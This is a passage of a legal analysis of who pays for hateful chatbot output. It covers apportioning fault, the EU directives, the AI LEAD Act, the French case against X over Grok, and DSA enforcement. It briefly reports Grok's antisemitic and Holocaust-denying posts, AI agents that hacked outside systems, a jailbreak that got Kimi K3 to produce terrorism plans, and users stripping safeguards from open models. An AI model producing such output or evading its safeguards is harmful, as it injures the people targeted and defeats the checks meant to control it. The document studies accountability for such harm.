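In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault. According to Krook, it would have let a court presume causation if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. Courts could also have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence. The law might have helped the woman who stayed well, because some countries' fault rules cover losses that the product directive leaves out. It would have made those claims easier to prove, but she could have been compensated for humiliation only where national law already allowed it.

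Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Some papers still present the proposal as pending or as usable law. Krook's paper, from March 2025, was formally right at the time because the proposal had not yet been withdrawn. Namvarpour and colleagues, in a paper for a conference that opened 12 days after the notice, relied on the "emerging" directive to argue that Replika's maker could be liable. Their argument from the product liability directive doesn't depend on the withdrawn proposal, but the rest of their case for liability has lost its legal basis.

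*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new proposal on AI liability in an October 2026 debate. The centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The comparison doesn't address the main gap for hateful output, which is that the product directive covers a chatbot that makes someone ill, as it covers the charger, but not one that only humiliates them. Van Sparrentak also wants a law that covers testing and development, where the directive is weaker because manufacturers aren't liable for products they have neither placed on the market nor put into service.

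## Dividing responsibility among the parties

If the woman wins against both the shop and the developer, the court still has to decide how much each of them pays and what happens to the share of blame belonging to a user nobody can find. Under the EU's new directive, an injured person can generally claim the whole sum from any company that is liable for the damage, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves under national law. American states use several rules, and on the same facts the choice of rule can change her compensation by tens of thousands of dollars.

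### From findings to payments

Under comparative fault, jurors give each responsible party a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. A Restatement from 2000 on dividing liability suggests that they consider how risky each party's conduct was, what the party knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. A replay test helps them assess that connection, but its figures overlap, so jurors can't copy them onto the verdict form. They have to use their judgement, and another jury could reasonably divide responsibility differently.

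Suppose the woman's compensable loss is $100,000, and the jury assigns 30% of the responsibility to an untraceable user who did most of the baiting, 45% to the shop and 25% to the developer.

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share, so the woman recovers $70,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from either company. That company can then seek contribution, meaning reimbursement from the other for its part. If the court divides the missing user's share in proportion to the companies' own shares, the shop bears 45/70 of the total and the developer 25/70.

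California mixes the two rules. Defendants there are generally jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost earnings, but only severally liable for distress, humiliation and damage to reputation. The figures in the last column apply if $20,000 of the woman's loss is economic.

| | Several | Joint and several | California's mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop pays | $45,000 | $64,286 | $48,857 |
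| Developer pays | $25,000 | $35,714 | $27,143 |
| User pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Woman recovers** | **$70,000** | **$100,000** | **$76,000** |

The mixture is bad for victims of hateful output, because most of what they lose is not economic.

If the shop goes bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the developer pay the whole $100,000, although the jury found it only 25% responsible. Critics of the rule usually object to this. But under several liability, the developer would pay only $25,000, and the woman, who was not responsible at all, would go without the other $75,000.

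In Texas, a defendant is generally jointly liable only if its share of responsibility is more than 50%. Neither company's share is that high here, so the woman would recover $70,000. But Texas lets defendants blame an unknown person only if they allege that he committed a crime, and baiting a chatbot usually isn't one. If the judge left the user off the verdict form and the jury kept the other shares in the same ratio, the shop would be 64% responsible and the developer 36%. The shop would then be jointly liable, and the woman could collect her full damages from it. Who appears on the verdict form can therefore matter as much as the rule on joint liability.

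### Comparing a defect with carelessness

The jury's task is stranger if the developer is strictly liable, for example because a faulty update switched off its filter even though the developer had taken every precaution. Unlike the shop, the developer was not careless, so its share would be zero if the jurors compared only carelessness. Strict liability would then have no effect whenever a careless party was also involved.

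The Supreme Court of California faced this problem in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), about a driver who died after being thrown from a car with an allegedly defective door latch. The court acknowledged the objection that carelessness and strict liability are too different to compare, but trusted juries to compare them anyway. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, decided the same year, a shopping cart had broken and injured a customer's foot. The jury found the supermarket both careless and strictly liable, and the cart's maker only strictly liable. It assigned 80% of the responsibility to the supermarket and 20% to the maker, and the court upheld those shares. The supermarket and the cart maker are in much the same position as the shop and the developer, but the decision doesn't explain how a later jury should choose its own percentages.

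Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, treats each output as a composite of the intentions of the people who choose the model's training objective and data, write its system prompt and type the messages. Hilbert holds each party more responsible the more specifically its intention shaped the output and the more foreseeable the harm was. In the shop example, the user asked for abuse, the shop asked for edginess, and the developer wanted a model that follows instructions.

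This ranks the parties sensibly but doesn't assign percentages. It could also give the largest share to the user, from whom the woman can collect nothing. Hilbert would keep joint and several liability where the contributions can't be separated, which would protect her. That would cover the replies that appeared in the replay test only when the instruction, the baiting and the missing filter were all present.

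Hilbert also accepts that shares are hard to prove when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. One suggested model is the US Superfund law on contaminated land, under which polluters who say they owe less must prove it. A similar rule for chatbots would make the shop and the developer pay for the replay tests. They already hold the prompts and logs, so this seems fairer than asking the woman to reconstruct their system.

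### When the user meant harm

A user who deliberately uses a chatbot to attack someone is more blameworthy than a shop that wrote a silly prompt. If jurors raised the user's share to 80%, the woman would recover only $20,000 under several liability. The companies would pay less because the person they failed to stop was especially malicious.

In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a man shot by an unknown gunman in a Wal-Mart car park sued over poor security. Florida's highest court did not let the store and the landlord reduce their liability by sharing it with the gunman, since his was the kind of crime that security should prevent. A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a case about an assault at a bar. The jury had put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim, and the bar had to pay only its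 20% of the damages for pain and suffering.

The Florida reasoning applies well to hateful output, because a filter is meant partly to resist hostile users. But a court would have to decide what the user intended. A user who wanted to hurt the woman resembles the gunman. A user who had never heard of her and wanted to see whether the chatbot would say something vile may have been merely careless, and a Florida jury could then assign him a share of the responsibility. The woman would therefore do better in Florida than in California if she could show that the user meant to hurt her, but worse if he was only careless.

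### Indemnity clauses

The shop and the developer may have agreed in advance who will pay, using an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Suppose the developer's licence requires the shop to cover any claim that results from the shop's instructions. Under joint and several liability, the shop would then bear the whole $100,000 instead of $64,286. If the shop could pay only $40,000, the developer would have to pay the other $60,000, because the woman never signed the licence and it can't reduce what she is owed.

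The shop would argue that the clause doesn't apply to the developer's own failure to make the filter compulsory. Courts often require clear wording before they make one business pay for another's carelessness. A more useful clause might have the developer cover the shop as long as the shop leaves the filter on, which would give the shop a financial reason to keep it on.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by a critic of tort liability for software, proposes relying much more heavily on contracts. AI systems would negotiate the terms for each customer, and a florist would get more generous cover than a hospital. Lawmakers could set minimum standards, and developers that took part would get protection from tort claims. The essay argues that this would pay out more predictably than lawsuits, in which a few lucky claimants win large sums.

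The main difficulty, which a reader raised in a comment under the essay, is that an injured stranger has no contract with anyone. The essay allows for terms that compensate bystanders, but the woman would depend on terms that the shop and the developer negotiated without her, and both would save money by valuing an insult at very little.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

These disputes mostly disappear when one group of companies does everything, as xAI and X did with Grok in July 2025. Under the invented percentages, users would bear 30% of the responsibility to someone whom Grok abused that month, and xAI would bear the other 70%. Whether an instruction or a missing filter contributed more wouldn't change xAI's share, because xAI was responsible for both. xAI couldn't blame a customer for ignoring its advice, and an indemnity from X would only move money within the group.

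The claimant might also recover more from one company than from two. In Texas, xAI's 70% would exceed the threshold for joint liability, so it would owe the full $100,000 even if the users were on the verdict form. Two separate companies with 45% and 25% would owe $70,000 between them for the same mistakes. A developer can therefore reduce its potential liability by licensing its model to others instead of running the chatbot itself.

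In states with several liability, the parties would still dispute the users' share, and the claimant would have to prove a compensable harm and a defect or carelessness. X and xAI are legally separate even though they belong to the same group, so a careful claimant would sue both. X could argue that Section 230 protects it because a different company's software wrote the posts. If that argument succeeded, it would matter little to the claimant as long as xAI could pay.

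### The American Law Institute's project

Several proposals would settle some of these questions before anyone sues. The American Law Institute's Principles on civil liability for AI may have the most influence on judges. The Institute's Council approved the project in October 2024, and Mark Geistfeld is drafting it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. According to The ALI Adviser, Geistfeld said at the launch that the hard questions included the division of responsibility along the AI supply chain and the wide use of open-source code.

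Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, lists the allocation of liability among developers, deployers, integrators and users as a subject discussed. Geistfeld described the aim as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". He expects courts to face problems of probability familiar from cases about medicines and toxic substances.

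The project is still in draft. According to the American Law Institute, its participants include judges, law professors and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Companies that could be defendants can therefore comment on the rules, but so can people with no such interest. The finished text would not bind courts, and it is unlikely to specify each party's percentage of responsibility. Because it covers only physical harm, it would help someone attacked by a chatbot's follower more than someone insulted by a chatbot.

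Commentators disagree about whether the Principles should favour strict liability. According to a summary in the ALI Adviser, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that wider liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. Another article listed there defends negligence as the main basis for judging the developers of foundation models.

### The AI LEAD Act

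Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims over AI in federal court. Its definition of harm includes reputational injury and emotional distress (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*, 2025), so the woman might be able to sue without showing an illness or a false statement. The First Amendment would still limit what she could win.

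The bill gives most of the responsibility to developers. A deployer is liable like a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and a use that the developer intended is neither. The court must dismiss a deployer that has done neither if the developer is in the case and able to pay. In the shop example, that would produce these results:

| Situation | Who would probably answer to the woman |
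| --- | --- |
| The developer allows edgy instructions and can pay | The developer alone |
| The shop got round the developer's ban on edgy instructions | The shop, and the developer if its own design was also at fault |
| The developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach | The shop, to the same extent as the developer |

This protects the woman if the developer is missing, and a shop that pays in its place can try to recover the money from the developer. But if the developer allows edgy instructions, the shop, which has 45% of the responsibility, drops out of the federal case because the bill has no rule for a deployer that is merely careless. She could probably still sue the shop under state negligence law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

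The bill's rule for shared fault is also muddled. It makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole harm, while liability for only a portion is several liability. A court could read the sentence either way, so it is unclear whether the companies would have to cover the untraceable user's $30,000 share.

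The ban on contract terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability could affect indemnity clauses. If a licence made the shop cover the developer's own mistakes, the shop would lose its right to recover from the developer, so it would have a good argument that the clause was unenforceable.

Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, where parents can sue the manufacturer. Child safety groups, the AI company Bria, and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Bria's representative said the bill would be most valuable for setting clear standards, not for punishing companies afterwards.

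Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review raises a narrower objection: the bill would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards, which may be unfair to defendants. Someone targeted by Grok's abusive output in July 2025 could benefit, since the time limit for suing is four years.

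The AI LEAD Act has been in committee since the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Senate push of September 2026

Hawley returned to the subject at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. He said that the makers of a recklessly built product should be held responsible for the damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead.

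Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives more of its terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Operators would face a separate test based on knowledge and recklessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but Hawley's own release, which Targeted News Service carried, used the word "announced".

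The bill would not help the woman, because it amends a hacking statute and posting hateful content is not hacking. Its separate tests for makers and users could still be a model for a law on chatbots, though they establish who is liable and not how much each party pays.

A House proposal is closer to her situation. In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

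### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the only one of the four measures in force. It bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, which should keep the chatbot off the verdict form. If the shop could persuade jurors that Grok or some other model "acting on its own" was 40% responsible, the woman would lose 40% of her compensation under several liability, because a chatbot has no money to pay her.

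The law does not otherwise change how responsibility is divided among the parties. A sceptic could fairly say that most judges would reject the forbidden argument anyway, as the Canadian tribunal did in the Air Canada case. The law is still useful because claimants in California no longer have to spend time rebutting that argument.

Congress could still override it. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but replace state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress seems to have become less inclined to override state laws since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that none of the three main bills on advanced AI then before Congress would override stronger state laws.

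### Models that anyone can download

All of these rules work only if there is a defendant who can pay. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. Suppose a stranger downloads such a model, retrains it to stop refusing racist requests and connects it to an anonymous social media account, where it abuses the woman. The stranger is now both the user and the deployer, and no company has logs of the model's use or can shut it down.

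If a jury gave the stranger 85% of the responsibility and the developer 15%, she would recover $15,000 under several liability. She would recover nothing if the developer had no responsibility, which is quite possible because the stranger removed the developer's safeguards. The social network where the abuse appeared may be able to pay, but Section 230 would probably protect it because the words came from someone else's chatbot.

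Joint and several liability would give her $100,000 if the developer had any share. But a developer that could owe full damages for harm caused by any stranger's changes to its model might stop publishing weights. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, saying that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. 葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce plans for terrorism and assassination.

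Hilbert would let responsibility shift to deployers and users if the developer gave adequate warnings. That works when a shop runs a downloaded model, because the shop can be found and may be insured, but not when the person who ignored the warning is anonymous.

The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for open models. It spares developers from strict liability for harm that a substantial modification alone caused, but a modification counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. People strip safeguards from open models so often that a claimant could argue any developer should anticipate it. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, though that wouldn't remove copies already on people's computers.

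The EU's new directive, by contrast, excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable as the manufacturer, so an injured customer would usually have someone to sue, unlike the victim of an anonymous hobbyist.

A compensation fund could pay victims without establishing who was responsible. Hilbert points to the American vaccine programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards are settlements that don't determine whether a vaccine caused the injury. But a model that is free to download has no sale to tax. The money would probably have to come from paid chatbot services, whose customers would be compensating people for abuse that other companies' models produced.

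## When regulators and prosecutors act

Rules for dividing damages are no use when nobody has a claim, as with Grok's Auschwitz post in the United States. A prosecutor or regulator can act without a claimant, because some statutes treat certain conduct as an offence against the public, and others give companies duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. What the authority has to prove varies a good deal:

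| Action | What the authority has to prove | What it can leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French prosecution for Holocaust denial | A public denial, and a responsible person who acted intentionally | Whether the post injured anyone |
| Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | A very large service failed to assess or reduce a serious risk | Who or what wrote a particular post |
| EU AI Act | The developer of a very capable model failed to test it or reduce its risks | Whether a particular reply was illegal |
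| Data protection law | A company used personal data unlawfully | Whether the chatbot's replies were hateful |

### The French criminal case

The French case began in January 2025, when Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and a senior official each reported suspicions that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference. On 9 July 2025 prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate. The Paris public prosecutor's office named two suspected offences, both about tampering with computer systems or extracting data from them (Parquet de Paris, 2025). It did not mention hateful output, although Grok had praised Hitler on 8 July.

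Three government ministers complained to the prosecutors about Grok's Auschwitz post of 17 November. One of them, Roland Lescure, said the post could amount to racist defamation and denial of crimes against humanity, according to heise online's *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*. Two campaign groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and SOS Racisme, also announced a complaint and reported the post to a police platform for illegal content and to Arcom, France's media regulator. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the prosecutors added the post to their existing investigation and said they would analyse "the functioning of the AI". A criminal investigator has a better chance than a journalist of finding out why Grok wrote the post.

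Investigators searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026 with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. According to Parquet de Paris (2026), the prosecutors also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April because they had managed X at the time of the events. Neither of them attended the interviews.

On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, and asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation. This status requires serious or consistent evidence that a person took part in an offence. It can lead to a trial, but the judges can also drop the case. If the people summoned don't appear, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor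 opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

Most of the nine listed counts concern child abuse images, sexual deepfakes or data, and the last is denial of a crime against humanity. The prosecutors did not specify which person they suspect of which offence. Yaccarino would be an odd defendant on the denial count, because she left X four months before Grok posted about Auschwitz.

The judges do not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. In late August, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was using a forthcoming book to call for Musk's formal investigation.

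### Finding a human denier

Press reports often describe the last count as complicity. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2026), called it "complicity in denying crimes against humanity". But in their May statement, the prosecutors (Parquet de Paris, 2026) used "complicity" for the child abuse images and described the denial as "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok".

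The choice of word matters because French law defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps or instigates an offence. A court can convict an accomplice without identifying the main offender, but somebody must have committed the main offence. Grok can't have committed it, because software is not a legal person and has no criminal intent. The user had asked a question, and the false claims were in Grok's reply. The convicted denier whose message started the thread is responsible for that message, but he didn't write the reply.

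The prosecutors' wording avoids some of this difficulty by treating Grok as a means of publication, like a printing press, but they still need a person who used it to deny the Holocaust. French media law may help, because it often holds the head of a publication responsible before the author. The French justice ministry (Ministère de la Justice, 2026) cites a 1963 case in which a court convicted a publisher of spreading false news over a story his journalist had invented. That offence also requires bad faith.

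Applying that approach to Grok would raise two problems. First, the head of an online publication is normally responsible for material that was fixed before publication and could therefore have been checked. xAI would say that Grok composes and posts its replies within seconds. The prosecutors could answer that an output filter can check a draft in that time, though a filter's mistake is not a human decision. Second, the same media rules generally exclude criminal liability for companies. If those rules apply, the prosecutors would need to convict an individual of the denial, even if they could prove other counts against the three companies.

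Intent is probably the hardest element to prove. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to deny the gas chambers. *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (LDH and SOS Racisme, 2025) argues that the post was foreseeable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and its moderation is lacking. That argument would be useful in a design defect claim but is much weaker in a criminal court, because someone who should have foreseen a denial did not necessarily intend one.

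Prosecutors would have a better theory if they focused on what happened after Grok posted. If a manager knew what the post said and chose to leave it up for two days, that would be a deliberate human act. Internal messages from those two days could therefore be more useful as evidence than anything in the model. Prosecutors would still have to show who knew what the post said and that this person had the power to remove it.

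A bill described by the French Sénat would clarify the denial offence and let courts bar offenders from elected office, a penalty clearly meant for human politicians.

### Whether the case is political

X's main public response is that the case is political. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the company accused the prosecutors of distorting French law "to serve a political agenda and, ultimately, restrict free speech". After the search of its offices, X called the allegations baseless, and Musk called the search a "political attack".

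Some facts support X's suspicion. Bothorel belongs to President Macron's party, and ministers complained about the Auschwitz post. A prosecutor who publishes a book about her struggle with a suspect while the case is open gives people reason to doubt her impartiality. *France accuses Elon Musk of 'online harassment' of Europe leaders* (Oduah, 2026) reports that in October 2026 France's foreign minister accused Musk of "online harassment" of European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election. The prosecutors have also said repeatedly that they want X to comply with French law, which is more usually a regulator's aim than a prosecutor's.

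But a complainant's politics don't make the post lawful. Holocaust denial has been a crime in France since 1990, and the investigating judges do not take orders from ministers. X's answer is more persuasive about the original allegations than about the post. Those allegations depend on a disputed theory about how X's algorithm worked, while the post was a false statement that a million people could read. X's answer also doesn't help the prosecutors find the person who intended the statement.

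### The Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can act against a company without identifying the person responsible for a hateful output. The law's strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each year these services must assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

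National law and other EU laws, not the DSA, determine whether hateful output is illegal, so a post can be illegal in France and lawful in another member state. The DSA also doesn't require a service to prevent every illegal post, so X could comply despite an occasional hateful reply from Grok. X could still break the law by never considering what Grok might do, even if Grok produced nothing hateful.

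After Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said X had to assess the risks from Grok because it "is integrated into X" (Euronews, 2025). On that view, X had this duty because it had put the chatbot into a service with tens of millions of European users, regardless of whether Grok's words are attributed to xAI, its users or nobody.

Poland asked the Commission to investigate on 9 July, the day after the "MechaHitler" posts. The Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, complained in Renew Europe's *Lessons from Grok* (2025) that the Commission was "slow and soft", and asked whether there was a "regulatory vacuum" for AI-generated content. On 19 September the Commission sent X written questions about Grok, including some about its antisemitic output. After the Auschwitz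 post, Regnier called Grok's output "appalling", according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). The Commission still did not open a formal case over it.

The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026, after users got Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted the required assessment before launch. The Commission also extended an older investigation to cover X's plan to let a Grok-based system choose which posts people see. The full announcement, which IT-Online reprinted, gives sexual images as its example of illegal content and mentions Grok's antisemitic posts only as background. The investigation's wording still covers illegal hateful output, but X could reasonably expect most of the questions to be about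 images.

The antisemitic posts led to a meeting and a questionnaire, while the images led to a formal case within weeks. This is probably because sexual images of children are illegal throughout the EU, and officials can recognise them without taking a political position. Vergnolle calls this the case where illegality is "least in doubt", and asks what the Commission could achieve with more contested material if it fails here.

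Vergnolle found that X left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports, which could be central to the case. X might answer that Grok is a separate product from a separate company. After examining the corporate and technical links and identifying three variants of Grok, Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed it, either as part of its own service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, it can use the reports themselves to prove the omission, without a replay test.

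Writing a report is not enough, because a platform can understate the risk in it. According to Vergnolle, one of X's reports called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its dissemination as a "low risk item". A platform could likewise class hateful output as low risk. The Commission would then have to show that this judgement was unreasonable, using evidence of how the chatbot behaved and what its safeguards could do.

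The Commission's investigation of Grok was still open on 3 December 2026, nearly 17 months after the "MechaHitler" posts. The Commission has fined X only once so far under the DSA, €120 million in December 2025, over misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data. That fine came two years after the case opened. At the same pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

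X could then spend years in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the €120 million fine and that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company. X has still changed some of its practices. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the faults behind the fine.

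### ChatGPT as a search engine

Grok came under these rules because it was part of a large social network. On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied them to ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot it has designated in its own right (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

The Commission had to fit ChatGPT into a category that legislators wrote with services like Google Search in mind. In February, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) noted that ChatGPT composes an answer, while a search engine traditionally lists links. It argued that the classification should depend on what the service does for users. The Commission took a similar view. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service"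 that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing how its service might spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights. This partly answers Gozi's question about a vacuum, but a chatbot that never searches the web might still fall outside the category, and a smaller one is exempt from the strictest duties. The shop's chatbot is far below the threshold. The social network that hosts the shop's page may be above it. If so, the network would have to consider the risk from automated accounts in general, but not the woman's complaint.

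### What the AI Act adds

The DSA regulates the service where the words appear, while the EU's AI Act also gives duties to the developer. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with hostile prompts, report serious incidents, and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society. An update that made a popular model produce antisemitic output for millions of people might qualify as such a risk, but one post about one woman almost certainly would not. The Act has no general ban on hateful output, but it requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

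A ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in the first week of December 2026. Legislators could describe that conduct fairly precisely. But a ban on hateful chatbots would need a definition of hatred that worked in 27 countries and still allowed chatbots to quote, translate and explain hateful text for good reasons.

### Action outside the European Union

A Turkish court acted faster than the Commission, restricting Grok within days after it insulted President Erdoğan and made derogatory comments about Islam in July 2025. Reports differ on what the court ordered. According to The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk's AI chatbot's antisemitism extremely seriously*, it banned the posts, while The National (2025) reports that it ordered a temporary shutdown of Grok in Turkey. Blocking posts is quick because nobody has to establish why the chatbot wrote them, but it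 leaves the cause in place, so the chatbot can write similar posts again.

In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab, the company behind the chatbot Lee Luda, to pay 103.3 million won (then about $93,000), mainly for reusing private messages without proper consent. The case is sometimes cited as a penalty for hateful output, but it was about data. Under the same rules, a company that had trained an equally abusive chatbot on lawfully obtained text would have paid nothing.

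Data protection law can still apply to some hateful output. When the shop's chatbot posts about a named woman, it uses her personal data, and European law requires such data to be accurate. She could complain to a regulator about a false claim that she had a criminal conviction. The accuracy rule is little help against an insult, and it doesn't help against Holocaust denial because EU data protection law does not cover the dead.

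British regulators have used similar powers. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened investigations into X and xAI in February 2026, when the media regulator Ofcom was already investigating Grok. Both acted after the scandal over sexual images. No British penalty for hateful output appears to have followed, although the government condemned Grok's posts about football disasters in March.

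American authorities have much less room to act, since the First Amendment restricts regulators as well as courts. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could pursue a developer that advertised a filter it didn't have, because that would deceive customers. It could not fine the developer simply because the chatbot's output was vile. No American agency appears to have penalised a company for hateful output as such. *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (Swindle, 2025) reports that in July 2025, while the European Commission was calling in xAI over the antisemitic posts, the US military signed a deal with the company.

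### What a regulator can order

A court ruling usually addresses only the claimant's injury. The Hamburg court's order could stop xAI from repeating a statement about Campact, but it did not protect anyone else whom Grok might describe falsely. The Commission, by contrast, can require changes for every user in the EU. It can demand information before anyone has sued, impose interim measures, and accept binding commitments from a company. When it finds a breach, it can set deadlines for a fix and charge periodic penalties if the company misses them, as it did with X's earlier faults, according to eucrim.

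The European Commission can also preserve evidence. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* describes an order to keep the kind of material that an injured person would otherwise have to ask for in a lawyer's letter. The Commission doesn't always use its strongest powers. According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, it saw no need for immediate measures against Grok in January 2026 because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters.

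DSA fines can also be larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, 240 times the €250,000 maximum for each breach of the Hamburg order. None of the fine would go to the people the chatbot abused. The DSA lets users of a service seek compensation for losses that a breach caused, but they have to bring their own claims and prove those losses.

### Official control over opinion

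These powers also make regulators more dangerous to free speech than a single claimant is. A government that can make a company change its chatbot for everyone can change what millions of people read about that government. Curbing hate speech and suppressing criticism of politicians can be hard to separate. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, but it also insulted Erdoğan and called Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, a "traitor". The European Conservative's *EU Commission Wants To Have a Word with Musk Over 'Antisemitic' AI*, a hostile account of the EU's response, reports that Poland said it was considering suspending X. The article presents the affair as a pretext for censoring X. That is unconvincing about the praise of Hitler, but even crude abuse of a prime minister is ordinary political speech in a democracy.

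Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that month that "freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence", according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025). He is right that Grok has no rights to lose, but the people who read it do. A Pole who asks a chatbot for criticism of the prime minister, for example, has an interest in an answer that the prime minister's colleagues have not shaped.

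Officials of any political leaning can apply this pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He relied on consumer protection law and described the rankings as possibly deceptive.

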